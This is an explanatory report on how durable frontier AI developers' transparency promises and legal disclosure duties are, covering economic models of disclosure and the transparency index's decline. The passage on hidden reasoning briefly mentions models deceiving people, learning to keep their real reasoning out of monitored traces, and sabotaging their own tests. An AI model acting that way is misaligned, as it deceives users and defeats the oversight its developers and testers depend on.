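# Durability of Transparency Commitments and Disclosure Duties for Frontier AI Developers

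## What frontier AI developers disclose, and what counts as withdrawing it

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and a few others. Several US state laws define frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Since 2023 these companies have published documents about the dangers of their products. They describe, for example, how they test whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, what the tests found and which safeguards they added. This disclosure was voluntary at first, but California has required some of it since January 2026, New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act imposes its own duties.

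Governments want these documents because the developers hold much of the evidence. Lawmakers may lock in the wrong measures if they act too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an evidence dilemma and presents California's law, SB 53, as a way to ease it. Under this scheme, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the claims. The scheme works only as long as companies keep disclosing that evidence, and disclosure can stop in several ways.

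### Who receives what

Some disclosures are public, such as the system card Anthropic publishes with each new model family, which reports benchmark scores, known limitations and safety test results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS. Anthropic also names METR, a research non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, as a private tester, and gives outside evaluators access through its programming interface. Business customers can find independent assessments of Anthropic's cybersecurity on its Trust Center, a web page for compliance documents.

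A developer can disclose the same fact to different audiences in different levels of detail. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, gave the example of data centre security. A developer could tell the public only that its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and tell its home government which of five security levels it has reached on a scale from the research institute RAND.

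The broadest document is the safety framework, which sets out how a developer assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Google DeepMind's framework defines "Critical Capability Levels", abilities that could lead to severe harm if the company added no safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework in December 2025. A model report, such as one of Anthropic's system cards, covers a single model and is normally published when that model is released. A company files an incident report to inform an authority that something has gone wrong. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

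Developers guard their training data more closely. Anthropic includes some training information in its system cards, but Belfield noted that companies often treat their datasets as commercially sensitive, because a dataset that rivals lack or do not know about is an advantage. He also reported critics' allegation that companies withhold full descriptions because these could expose scraped copyrighted works and supply evidence for lawsuits.

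A developer can use a model internally before selling it. New York will require large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to file recurring summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that current state guidance sets quarterly deadlines for these summaries.

### Promises and duties

A transparency commitment is a public promise to disclose information, with no law requiring it. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to publish information or report it to an authority. The wording of the two best-known sets of commitments shows how much leeway a promise can leave developers.

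On 21 July 2023 the White House announced that seven companies had agreed to eight commitments. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

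In the sixth commitment of the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to publish a report for every significant new public model release within scope. Each report was to cover the safety tests they had run, the limits on what the model is fit for, the model's effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They promised results on dangerous capabilities only as far as they themselves judged publication responsible.

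The promise was also narrow, applying only to models more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", which in July 2023 meant GPT-4, Claude 2 and their contemporaries. It is unclear whether that frontier stays fixed at its 2023 level or moves with each release. A fixed frontier would require a report for nearly every later flagship model, while a moving one would exempt any model that only matched its rivals. The companies set no deadline for the reports and named nobody to check them. They intended the promises to last until regulations covered largely the same issues.

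At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies from around the world made a fuller set of promises, including one to each publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The text, preserved in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also commits them to be open about how they carry out their other promises, except where publication would increase the danger or reveal commercial secrets to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit". If the companies cannot publish certain details, they should still give them to trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

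Belfield stressed the word "disproportionate". Under this wording, a company cannot withhold information only because it is commercially sensitive. It has to weigh that sensitivity against what society would gain from disclosure. This is stricter than a plain exemption for trade secrets, but the company does the weighing, and the public cannot see the information it weighed. The signatories may also change their approach if they publicly explain each change and their reasons for it.

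A developer can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, but a disclosure duty lasts until a legislature, a court or a higher level of government removes it. A duty can also carry penalties, which in New York reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers. Anthropic has a separate document for each kind of commitment. It published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet California's SB 53 and other legal requirements. Its older Responsible Scaling Policy remains a voluntary statement of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. If Anthropic abandoned the Responsible Scaling Policy, California law would still require it to have a compliance framework.

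The federal government still relies mainly on voluntary commitments. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, a lawyer's overview from November 2026, includes among these a framework for government cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Bills in Congress would require audits and incident reports, but none has become law.

### Forms of withdrawal

Withdrawal means any step that ends or reduces disclosure, and some of these steps are much easier to spot than others.

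The plainest form of withdrawal is repeal, in which a legislature strikes a duty from the law or a company deletes a promise from its policy. An outsider can find the deletion by comparing versions, which is simple enough when the company keeps a changelog. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) on 8 July, and both list the earlier versions by date. If a company overwrites the old page instead, the outsider can compare versions only if somebody saved a copy.

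Silence means that a promised document never appears. Anyone can look for gaps by comparing lists of model releases and model reports. A gap proves little under the White House wording, though, because the company can reply that the model was not ahead of the frontier.

A delay can be detected by comparing the model's release date with the report's publication date. It breaks a promise only if there was a deadline. New York will require the report before or at deployment, but the 2023 commitments set no deadline.

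Dilution takes more work to detect. The document comes out on time and under its usual title, but with fewer tests or vaguer language, so a reader has to compare it with the previous one to see whether the company tested for the same dangers and still gives numbers and names the testers. Even a missing test may have an innocent explanation, since a company can sensibly drop one that every new model passes.

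CSIS found that developers may generally publish their frameworks in redacted or summarized form. If a developer marks redactions with black bars, readers can see that text is missing and compare editions to check whether redaction has increased. A summary does not mark what it omits, so readers cannot check it this way.

Non-enforcement is the hardest form of withdrawal to establish from outside, because the law stays the same while the authority stops acting on it. An absence of fines could mean that every developer complies or that nobody is checking. An outsider needs other evidence to tell which, such as a plainly late report that drew no response. Enforcement is already unclear in New York, where a state spokesperson declined to explain how it would work against companies that fail to register, according to The Paypers.

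These checks all require a public document. When a company cuts what it gives a government or an outside tester, the public has almost nothing to compare. Readers may notice that a tester's name is missing from the latest system card. Otherwise, they find out only if one of the parties discloses the change.

### Stock and flow

Information that is already public forms a stock, which nobody can recall. Future disclosure is a flow, and it can stop.

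Model weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output, are the clearest case of a stock, because a developer that publishes them cannot take back the copies that other people have downloaded. Test results are similar. OpenAI reported that its models o1-preview and o1-mini could help experts with operational planning for known biological threats. METR repeated the finding in its own survey, so it would remain available even if OpenAI took down the original. The White House commitments are now part of the stock too. The administration that obtained them has left office, but anyone can still read the text on its archived website.

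The flow of new disclosures has no such protection. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which assess the overall danger from its models and explain its decisions to continue developing them. If it stopped, the old reports would remain but no new ones would appear. Because the interval is stated, readers would at least know after six months that a report was overdue. The stock of past disclosures also becomes outdated. Tests of a 2024 model are weak evidence about a 2026 model, so the public can be badly informed within a year or two even if it keeps every page ever published.

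### Promises to pause and promises to publish

Safety frameworks contain promises about conduct, such as pausing under certain conditions, as well as promises to publish information. At Seoul the companies made both kinds of promise, including that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's survey, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had provisions for revising the framework itself.

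In February 2026, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. GovAI added that the company lowered none of its existing safeguards. The same revision expanded Anthropic's disclosure commitments by introducing the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. In April, according to its change log, Anthropic authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects members of its board, to request outside reviews of those reports. In a forum post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite conceded that readers could easily have taken the old policy for a binding promise to pause unilaterally,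 and held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

The revision expanded disclosure, but without a promise to pause, test results lost part of their meaning. Under the old policy, a reader who learned that a model had crossed a threshold without the required safeguards also knew that the company had promised to pause. Under the new one, the reader may learn more about the danger but less about what the company will do in response. Promises to publish are easier to check, because anyone can see whether a document came out on the day it was due, while a promise to pause isn't tested until the dangerous model exists.

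### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

Most of the dates for laws and federal orders are from CSIS.

- 21 July 2023: Seven companies agree to the White House commitments.
- 12 September 2023: Eight more companies join them.
- 19 September 2023: Anthropic issues the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy.
- 21 May 2024: Sixteen companies agree to the Seoul commitments.
- June 2024: The European Union enacts the AI Act.
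- September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoes SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53.
- 7 February 2025: The UK government adds signatories to its official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).
- September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- December 2025: Governor Kathy Hochul signs New York's RAISE Act.
- December 2025: President Donald Trump orders a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
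- January 2026: SB 53 takes effect.
- 24 February 2026: Anthropic drops its pause commitment and introduces Risk Reports.
- June 2026: A federal executive order creates a voluntary scheme for government access to models before release.
- 17 November 2026: New York's attorney general announces an AI enforcement unit.
- 18 November 2026: California proposes further safety legislation, as reported by Varona (2026), in *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*.
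- 1 December 2026: Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the federal FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws.

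## Why a company discloses, and why it later stops

A company keeps up a voluntary disclosure for as long as it gains more from disclosing than from withholding. Economists have modelled this choice since about 1980, mostly for sellers facing buyers and for listed companies facing investors. Their earliest result predicts that companies will disclose everything, good or bad. Frontier developers do not. Later models explain why, and also show how a company can stop disclosing even if its safety work has not changed.

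### How silence unravels

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asked what a law requiring sellers to disclose could add to a law against lying. He considered the seller with the most reason to hide things, a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. This seller offers boxes of apples, and buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds at most 100. If the label gives no number, buyers can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have written "at least three" and charged more. If the label reads "at least six", they can conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". The seller can foresee these conclusions, so he may as well print the true number.

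Economists call this process unraveling. Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 tell employers their grades, the rest average 2.9, so employers assume 2.9 for anyone who stays silent. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by disclosing. That leaves a silent group averaging 2.45, and those above 2.45 now gain by disclosing too. This continues until only the students at the very bottom have nothing to gain. No higher stopping point can last, because if employers assumed silent students averaged some higher grade P, everyone above P would disclose and the average of those still silent would be below P.

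By this logic, a reader who finds no biological weapons tests in a model report should assume the worst possible result, so every developer with a better result should publish it, and no disclosure duty would be necessary. But unraveling happens only if disclosure costs the company nothing, the disclosure is truthful and verifiable, and the audience knows that the company has the information.

Grossman assumed that sellers tell the truth, because the law punishes fraud and an honest seller can guarantee its claims. But he noted that buyers cannot verify every claim. They can have a diamond weighed, for example, but cannot check a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. Outsiders can similarly check a developer's score on a published test if they can rerun the test, but its statement that its safeguards are adequate is harder to check. Grossman argued that a warranty can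 serve the same purpose as disclosure when buyers cannot judge quality but can see a breakdown, because they will suspect any seller who offers less than full coverage. A warranty would work poorly for catastrophic risk, since the losses could exceed everything the developer owns.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result with a salesman who has many pieces of data about his product and may conceal any of them but not falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything he withholds is very unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom pointed out that this relies on a demanding assumption, that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

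He also considered a buyer who can absorb only a few of the items. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the weakest item reported. Model reports have a similar problem, because a developer has more test results than any reader could take in and has to select among them. A careful reader may learn from a dozen good scores mainly that the missing scores are no better.

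Many readers aren't that careful, or have never thought about the danger. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a monopolist whose product may have a harmful effect that only some consumers know to ask about. In the model, the firm is less likely to disclose the effect when more consumers are unaware of it. A business customer who has never heard of AI models sabotaging their own tests will not hold a missing sabotage test against the developer.

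### What a cost of disclosure changes

Unraveling fails if disclosure has any cost. Boyan Jovanovic in 1982 and Robert Verrecchia in 1983 added a fixed disclosure cost to the model. It can represent the expense of producing and checking the information, or the harm when competitors use it. In AI disclosure, most of this cost is secrecy value, which is what the company expects to lose if the information becomes known.

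Let x be the quality of a developer's safety work, spread evenly across companies from 0 to 1. Outsiders value a disclosing company at x and a silent company at the average x of all silent companies. Disclosure costs c, in the same units, so a company discloses if x − c exceeds the silent companies' average.

If every company below some threshold T stays silent, the silent average T/2. The company exactly at the threshold is indifferent between the two options, which gives

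T − c = T/2, and so T = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Quality needed to disclose (T) | Companies that stay silent | Average quality of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | n/a |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 60% | 0.3 |
| 0.5 or more | out of reach | all | 0.5 |

Consider a developer of middling quality, with x = 0.5. When disclosure costs 0.1, the developer nets 0.4 by disclosing, compared with the 0.1 that outsiders would credit it with if it said nothing. When the cost rises to 0.3, disclosure nets only 0.2, while silence is now worth 0.3, so the developer stops publishing. It need not be acting in bad faith, since its safety work is as good as before and it has no new bad result to hide.

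The change also reinforces itself, in a reversal of unraveling, because each company that stops disclosing raises the value outsiders place on silence and so encourages others to stop. Just after the cost rises to 0.3, outsiders still value silence at 0.1, so only companies below 0.4 find it worthwhile to stop. When they do, the average quality of silent companies rises to 0.2, which leads companies up to 0.5 to stop as well. The average then rises to 0.25 and the threshold to 0.55, and the threshold eventually levels off at 0.6.

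Disclosure also depends on how precise the information is. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) summarizes a later result of Verrecchia's that the threshold for disclosing information falls as its precision rises, because outsiders judge a company more harshly for withholding a precise figure. They would judge a developer less harshly for leaving out testers' vague impressions than for leaving out a score on a standard test. If tests become less exact, developers can stop disclosing the results with less of a penalty.

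Smith concludes from the cost model that a company concerned only with its market value would prefer to commit to silence before it knew its results. Averaged over all the results it might get, the gains from disclosing good news and the losses from revealing bad news cancel out, leaving only the cost of disclosure. In the example, companies lose 0.08 on average when c is 0.1 and 0.12 when c is 0.3. The public may still gain, because a rival can use what the company discloses.

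The signatories of the 2023 White House commitments instead promised reports on AI models they had not yet built. They presumably expected some benefit that the theoretical model leaves out, such as goodwill in Washington or milder regulation. If so, the promises are only as durable as that benefit, which could disappear with a change of administration.

For some distributions of quality, though not for the even spread used here, the same disclosure cost can sustain either a high or a low level of disclosure across an industry. Smith shows that no company is worse off at the low level and some are better off. An industry might then move from the high level to the low one merely because each developer had come to expect the others to disclose less.

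### Which facts are costly to reveal

A single fixed cost is a crude assumption, because some information helps competitors more than other information does. Smith distinguishes good news that discourages rivals from good news that attracts them. A company that has made a technical advance may want to publicize it, since rivals may respond by producing less. If the company learns that demand is strong for a product they all sell, it has a reason to keep that quiet, because rivals would be encouraged to expand.

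A frontier developer can advertise its lead by publishing a high benchmark score without showing rivals how to copy it, but publishing the training recipe would give the lead away. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of the industry, fits this distinction fairly well. It scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators of public disclosure. On average, the developers met 62% of the indicators on what their models could do, but only 20% of those on training data and 17% of those on computing power. Developers that released their model weights disclosed far more about such inputs than the others did. This fits the same explanation, since they had already given away their main secret, but they may simply have valued openness more.

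The same developers met just 24% of the indicators on risks. Fear of copying explains this less easily, since the results of a danger test teach a competitor little about how to build a model. Developers may instead worry about how other audiences would react. In work by Alfred Wagenhofer that Smith cites, a company whose good news could provoke an outsider into harming it may disclose only moderate results. A very capable model is good news for investors, but it may also lead a government to intervene. Some developers in 2023 may also have had little to report because they had run few tests.

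### Silence when there may be nothing to tell

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied facts that would move a company's share price without affecting its future earnings. Competitors cannot exploit such facts, so under the cost model managers have no reason to hide them, yet managers seemed to do so. One of Dye's explanations, which Smith sets out, is that outsiders do not know whether a manager has any information, and a manager who has none cannot prove it.

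Suppose that disclosure is free, quality again runs evenly from 0 to 1, and a developer has run no test with probability p. The silent are then a mixture. Some have no result and are of average quality, 0.5. The others have a result below some threshold T and are hiding it. Outsiders value silence at the average of the whole group, and a tested company stays silent if its result is below that value. Solving for the point where the two meet gives

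T = √p / (1 + √p).

If a quarter of developers have run no test, T is one third, so any tested developer in the bottom third can stay silent and pass for untested. Half of all developers then stay silent, and half of those are concealing a poor result. Even when only 1% of developers are untested, the worst 9% of tested developers still gain by staying silent.

Both explanations apply to AI companies, but to different facts. Smith considers the cost model the better fit where managers clearly have the information, as when companies redact contracts they must file with the US securities regulator. A developer surely knows what data it trained on, so its silence about that data suggests that disclosure would be costly. Outsiders find it much harder to tell whether a developer has tested an internal model for a particular danger, so Dye's explanation is more plausible there.

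If a company's safety framework commits it to run a certain test on every model, readers can infer that a result must exist, so leaving it out of a model report counts against the company. Later deleting the test from the framework doesn't immediately hide a result, but readers can no longer tell whether a gap in the next report means a bad score or no test.

### Why stopping can cost more than never starting

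These models treat each disclosure as a separate decision, but readers remember what a company published last year. Einhorn and Ziv (2008), in *Intertemporal Dynamics of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, extended the analysis to repeated decisions and found that a company that discloses voluntarily makes an implicit commitment to continue. In their setting, as Smith describes it, a company that has information in one period is more likely to have it in the next. After a company publishes a result, readers therefore have less reason to attribute later silence to a lack of information.

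Dye's case illustrates how large this effect could be. Suppose readers at first see a 25% chance that a developer has no test result, and value its silence at 0.33. After the developer publishes a result, they put the chance that it has none for its next model at 1%, and value silence about that model at only 0.09. A developer with a result of 0.2 could have kept quiet in the first case but has to publish in the second.

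Einhorn and Ziv conclude that managers are less willing to start disclosing because they can anticipate this. A survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, published in 2005, likewise found that executives avoid setting disclosure precedents they would have to maintain. A related fear, called the strategic ratchet effect, is that regulators will later require what a company now discloses voluntarily.

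Statistical evidence also suggests that precedent matters. *Structural State Dependence of Voluntary Disclosure Decisions* examined whether managers publish forecasts because they published them before, or because the same kinds of company keep making the same choice. Using a quasi-natural experiment, the study attributes 70.3% of the correlation between past and present forecast decisions to the past decisions themselves. This is a share of the correlation, not the share of forecasts decided by precedent. The figure also comes from companies whose investors wait for each forecast, and most readers of system cards are less attentive than those investors.

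Precedent may bind frontier developers less than it binds companies in more stable businesses. Einhorn and Ziv expect precedent to have a stronger effect when the business is stable and predictable, and when managers are cautious and think far ahead. Frontier AI is far from stable. A developer can say with some justification that last year's test no longer suits this year's model, and outsiders will struggle to tell a good reason from an excuse. The penalty for ending a disclosure shrinks further if several developers stop at once, because readers then have less reason to suspect any one of them.

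Concern for reputation, however, encourages disclosure. Managers of listed companies disclose bad news more often than the standard models can explain, and Smith suggests that they may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they stay silent. AI developers have also published unflattering results, such as OpenAI's finding on o1-preview and biological threats. But investors might have read that finding as a sign of a powerful model, so its publication alone is poor evidence of candour.

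### Where AI companies' secrecy value comes from

The most familiar reason for a company to stop disclosing is that rivals can copy what it publishes. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its hardware, the training compute and how the company built the dataset. Bommasani and colleagues observed that companies often call such information proprietary and say that sharing it would weaken their market position and endanger society. This kind of secret loses value as competitors catch up. A training method worth hiding in the month of release may be common knowledge two years later, which makes delaying disclosure a better choice than permanent secrecy.

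Copyright exposure gives companies a longer-lasting reason for secrecy. In 2023 none of the ten developers in the index scored a point for disclosing who had created its training data, what copyright or licence covered the data, or what it had done to limit copyright problems. The value of secrecy here is the expected legal loss it avoids, which is the chance that a claimant could use the information multiplied by the damages at stake. A rival's progress does not reduce that loss, but a court ruling or a settlement could. A company that has paid for a licence may even want to advertise that.

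Employee mobility can encourage a company either to disclose more publicly or to share less internally. California voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining a competitor, and an engineer who moves takes a lot of know-how along, even where trade secret law protects the documents. A secret that competitors can acquire by hiring one person is worth less, so the company should lose less by disclosing it. But the company can also respond by telling fewer of its own employees. The public then learns no more than before, and fewer insiders can notice when a published report leaves something out.

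The remaining source is the security of the models, which companies can present as a public interest more easily than the others. Before that, it helps to look at a disclosure that involved several of these motives.

### The case of hidden reasoning

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate text before they answer. Users can read this raw trace to see where an answer went wrong, and safety researchers can search it for signs that a model is deceiving people. A competitor can also train its own model on the trace to imitate the reasoning.

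OpenAI hid the raw reasoning traces from the start. When it released o1-preview in September 2024, it showed users a summary written by the model and gave three reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and its own wish to monitor the raw text. If OpenAI trained the traces to look acceptable, the model might learn to keep its real reasoning out of them, and the company could no longer use them to monitor what the model was doing. But untrained traces may contain things OpenAI would not want customers to see, so it hid them and acknowledged that this had disadvantages.

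Google's case is closer to a withdrawal. It had let developers read the raw traces of its Gemini 2.5 models in AI Studio, its site for trying out models. In May 2025 it replaced the traces with summaries, which it presented as better organized and easier to debug with. Some developers complained that they had lost the text they used for debugging.

Between the two decisions, it had become much clearer how useful a trace is to imitators. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model with its reasoning fully visible, and reported that smaller models improved markedly when trained on text R1 had written. In the cost model, this means c had risen. Google gave readability as its reason for the change, so the rise in c is only a plausible explanation.

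Everyone knows the traces exist, so the kind of doubt Dye describes played no part. Users also had little reason to read the change as bad news about Gemini, because OpenAI already hid its traces and had openly given competition as one reason. The summaries are also a mild form of dilution, since users cannot tell what they leave out.

OpenAI's monitoring argument deserves more weight than the commercial one because it identifies a safety benefit that publication could destroy. But while it is a reason to hide traces from ordinary users, it is a weak reason to hide them from an outside tester bound to confidentiality. If only the company reads the raw traces, the public has to trust its account of them.

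### Does secrecy protect security?

Companies that withhold technical details often argue that openness would help attackers, a claim computer security specialists have debated for decades. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) reviews that history for its relevance to AI. It traces scepticism about the claim to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy steals the system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later condensed this rule into the assumption that "the enemy knows the system being used".

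Hall and colleagues grant that hiding a design adds some protection to a system that is already well built, because an attacker first has to find out how it works. Relying mainly on secrecy is dangerous, because someone hostile may discover a hidden flaw while the owner feels safe. Publication brings in researchers who look for weaknesses, and it shows other designers which mistakes to avoid.

Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers promptly fix what they find. They also concede that much of the field's case for openness rests on folklore and institutional memory, with few written records. This broad professional consensus, built on experience, is weaker evidence than a measured comparison of open and closed systems would be.

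Under Kerckhoffs' rule, a cipher should stay secure even if an enemy knows its design, as long as the key stays secret. AI companies tend to lump together the two kinds of information that this rule separates. Passwords and unreleased model weights are like the key, and a developer can guard them closely while explaining in general terms how it does so. Its testing methods and the structure of its safeguards are more like the design. If a safeguard would fail once outsiders understood it, secrecy can only postpone the problem.

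The analogy to software flaws is weakest when the report itself contains dangerous knowledge. A software company can repair a flaw after researchers report it, and the published report then does little harm. A test report that described exactly how a model helped with a pathogen could guide an attacker for years, even if the developer updated the model. A developer therefore has good reason to publish the conclusion of such a test but withhold the procedure.

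Security researchers have settled on a compromise for fixable flaws, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The finder tells the developer privately, the developer gets time to repair the system, and the public learns of the flaw afterwards. This practice justifies a delay and a restricted first audience, but not permanent silence. It also justifies little of what OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report, since the size of a model is probably more useful to a rival than to an attacker. A developer that withholds a fixable flaw on security grounds should be able to say whom it has told and when it will tell everyone else.

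## What developers have withdrawn from their voluntary disclosures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score fell 17 points in 2025. Much of that fall came from changes in the survey, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published a year earlier. The cost model predicts less disclosure over this period, because disclosure has probably become more costly for frontier developers since 2023.

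### Three editions of the transparency index

In 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index scored each developer on 100 indicators, using information its team found in public documents. In 2024, the team asked companies to submit reports, which disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. For the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Two team members scored every indicator separately and agreed in 89% of cases. Each company could then correct or add to its entry, and the average score rose by nearly ten points between the first and final scoring.

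The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just over 40 in 2025, but each average covers a different set of companies. Nine of the fourteen companies from 2024 were included again in 2025, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) scored between 14 and 32.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
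| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |

The nine companies scored in both years averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six points, compared with 17 when the set of companies is allowed to change. IBM and Writer made large gains, but the average for the other seven dropped by almost 15 points. Of the six companies in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

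The questions also changed, so a company could lose points while publishing exactly as much as before. The researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. They deliberately made several harder. A developer could once earn a point for stating that its model was capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model for.

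All nine companies prepared their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to compile the reports for Anthropic and Mistral. Reports compiled by the researchers scored about half as much as those the companies prepared, partly because a company can add information that outsiders could not find. Some of Mistral's 37-point fall may therefore have occurred because it did not prepare its own report.

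Companies also disclose less when they decline to take part, which became much more common. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. One company that declined said it did not see itself as an AI developer, another thought this sort of transparency inappropriate for companies that sell to enterprises, and a third said its team was too busy.

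In their strictest comparison, Wan and colleagues looked at the same companies and the nine unchanged indicators. They give examples rather than a count, so their analysis establishes that companies withdrew information but not how many points the companies lost as a result.

AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, stopped disclosing several figures about its models, even though it scored far higher in 2025 than in 2023. In 2024 it disclosed that it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (short pieces of text), using 6 × 10²³ computing operations and 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours of energy. It also estimated the carbon emissions, though only as a range of 2 to 300 tonnes. For its 2025 model it gave none of these figures and instead referred to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes.

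OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, which it had previously identified as Microsoft Azure. In the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI also described how reviewers and automated classifiers look for misuse, and when it warns, suspends or bans a user. The o3 system card contains far less about enforcement.

Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and no list of restricted topics comparable to the one it gave for Llama 2. It used to state how many chips it trained on, but now gives the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours. Wan and colleagues also count this change as a partial loss, which is debatable because chip-hours are a better guide to total computing power than the number of chips. Mistral's clearest loss reflects a change of business, from a flagship model with open weights in the 2024 index to one without them in 2025.

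Companies now admit more often that they are withholding something. Anthropic said the information was proprietary for each of 27 indicators. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information for 33 indicators, and Google for 30. Google sometimes gave a specific reason, such as that competitors could work out its approach if they knew both a model's computing power and its size. These admissions rule out Dye's explanation for silence, that the company may have nothing to disclose.

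The December 2025 edition is still the latest. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a broader annual survey, repeats that edition's finding that transparency declined in 2025 after improving the year before.

### Which companies disclose more

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed the most in 2025. The four in the index (IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs and Amazon) averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Meta and Midjourney, which the researchers classed as consumer companies, averaged about 23. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more because they take on a model's risks when they build it into their own products. IBM advertises its models by contrasting them with rivals trained on pirated data, so it would lose a selling point if it kept its own data secret.

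IBM and Writer may also have less to hide. IBM put the total cost of its Granite model at $10 million, and Writer put its model's at $7–8 million, while the largest developers spend billions on computing. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most opaque about the models thought to have used the most computing power, from which competitors would have the most to learn. They nevertheless see the wide spread in scores as evidence that openness is mainly a company's own choice. On the 34 indicators about data, computing power and other inputs, IBM earned every point and Mistral none. But no frontier developer scored above 46 overall, so IBM's 95 is weak evidence that OpenAI or Google could be as open without losing more by it.

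The 2023 index found that developers with open model weights disclosed more, but that link has weakened. The five open-weight developers averaged 50 points in 2025, against 35 for the others, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for the whole difference. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, whose open models are the best known, averaged 30. Copyright might explain part of this, because a company can publish its weights without giving claimants a list of the works it trained on.

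Signatories of the European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, scored 11 points higher than non-signatories, but the gap shrinks to about four points when IBM is excluded. The Code appeared midway through the scoring, and the researchers, one of whom helped write it, doubt that it affected the results. Companies that already published more may have found it easier to sign.

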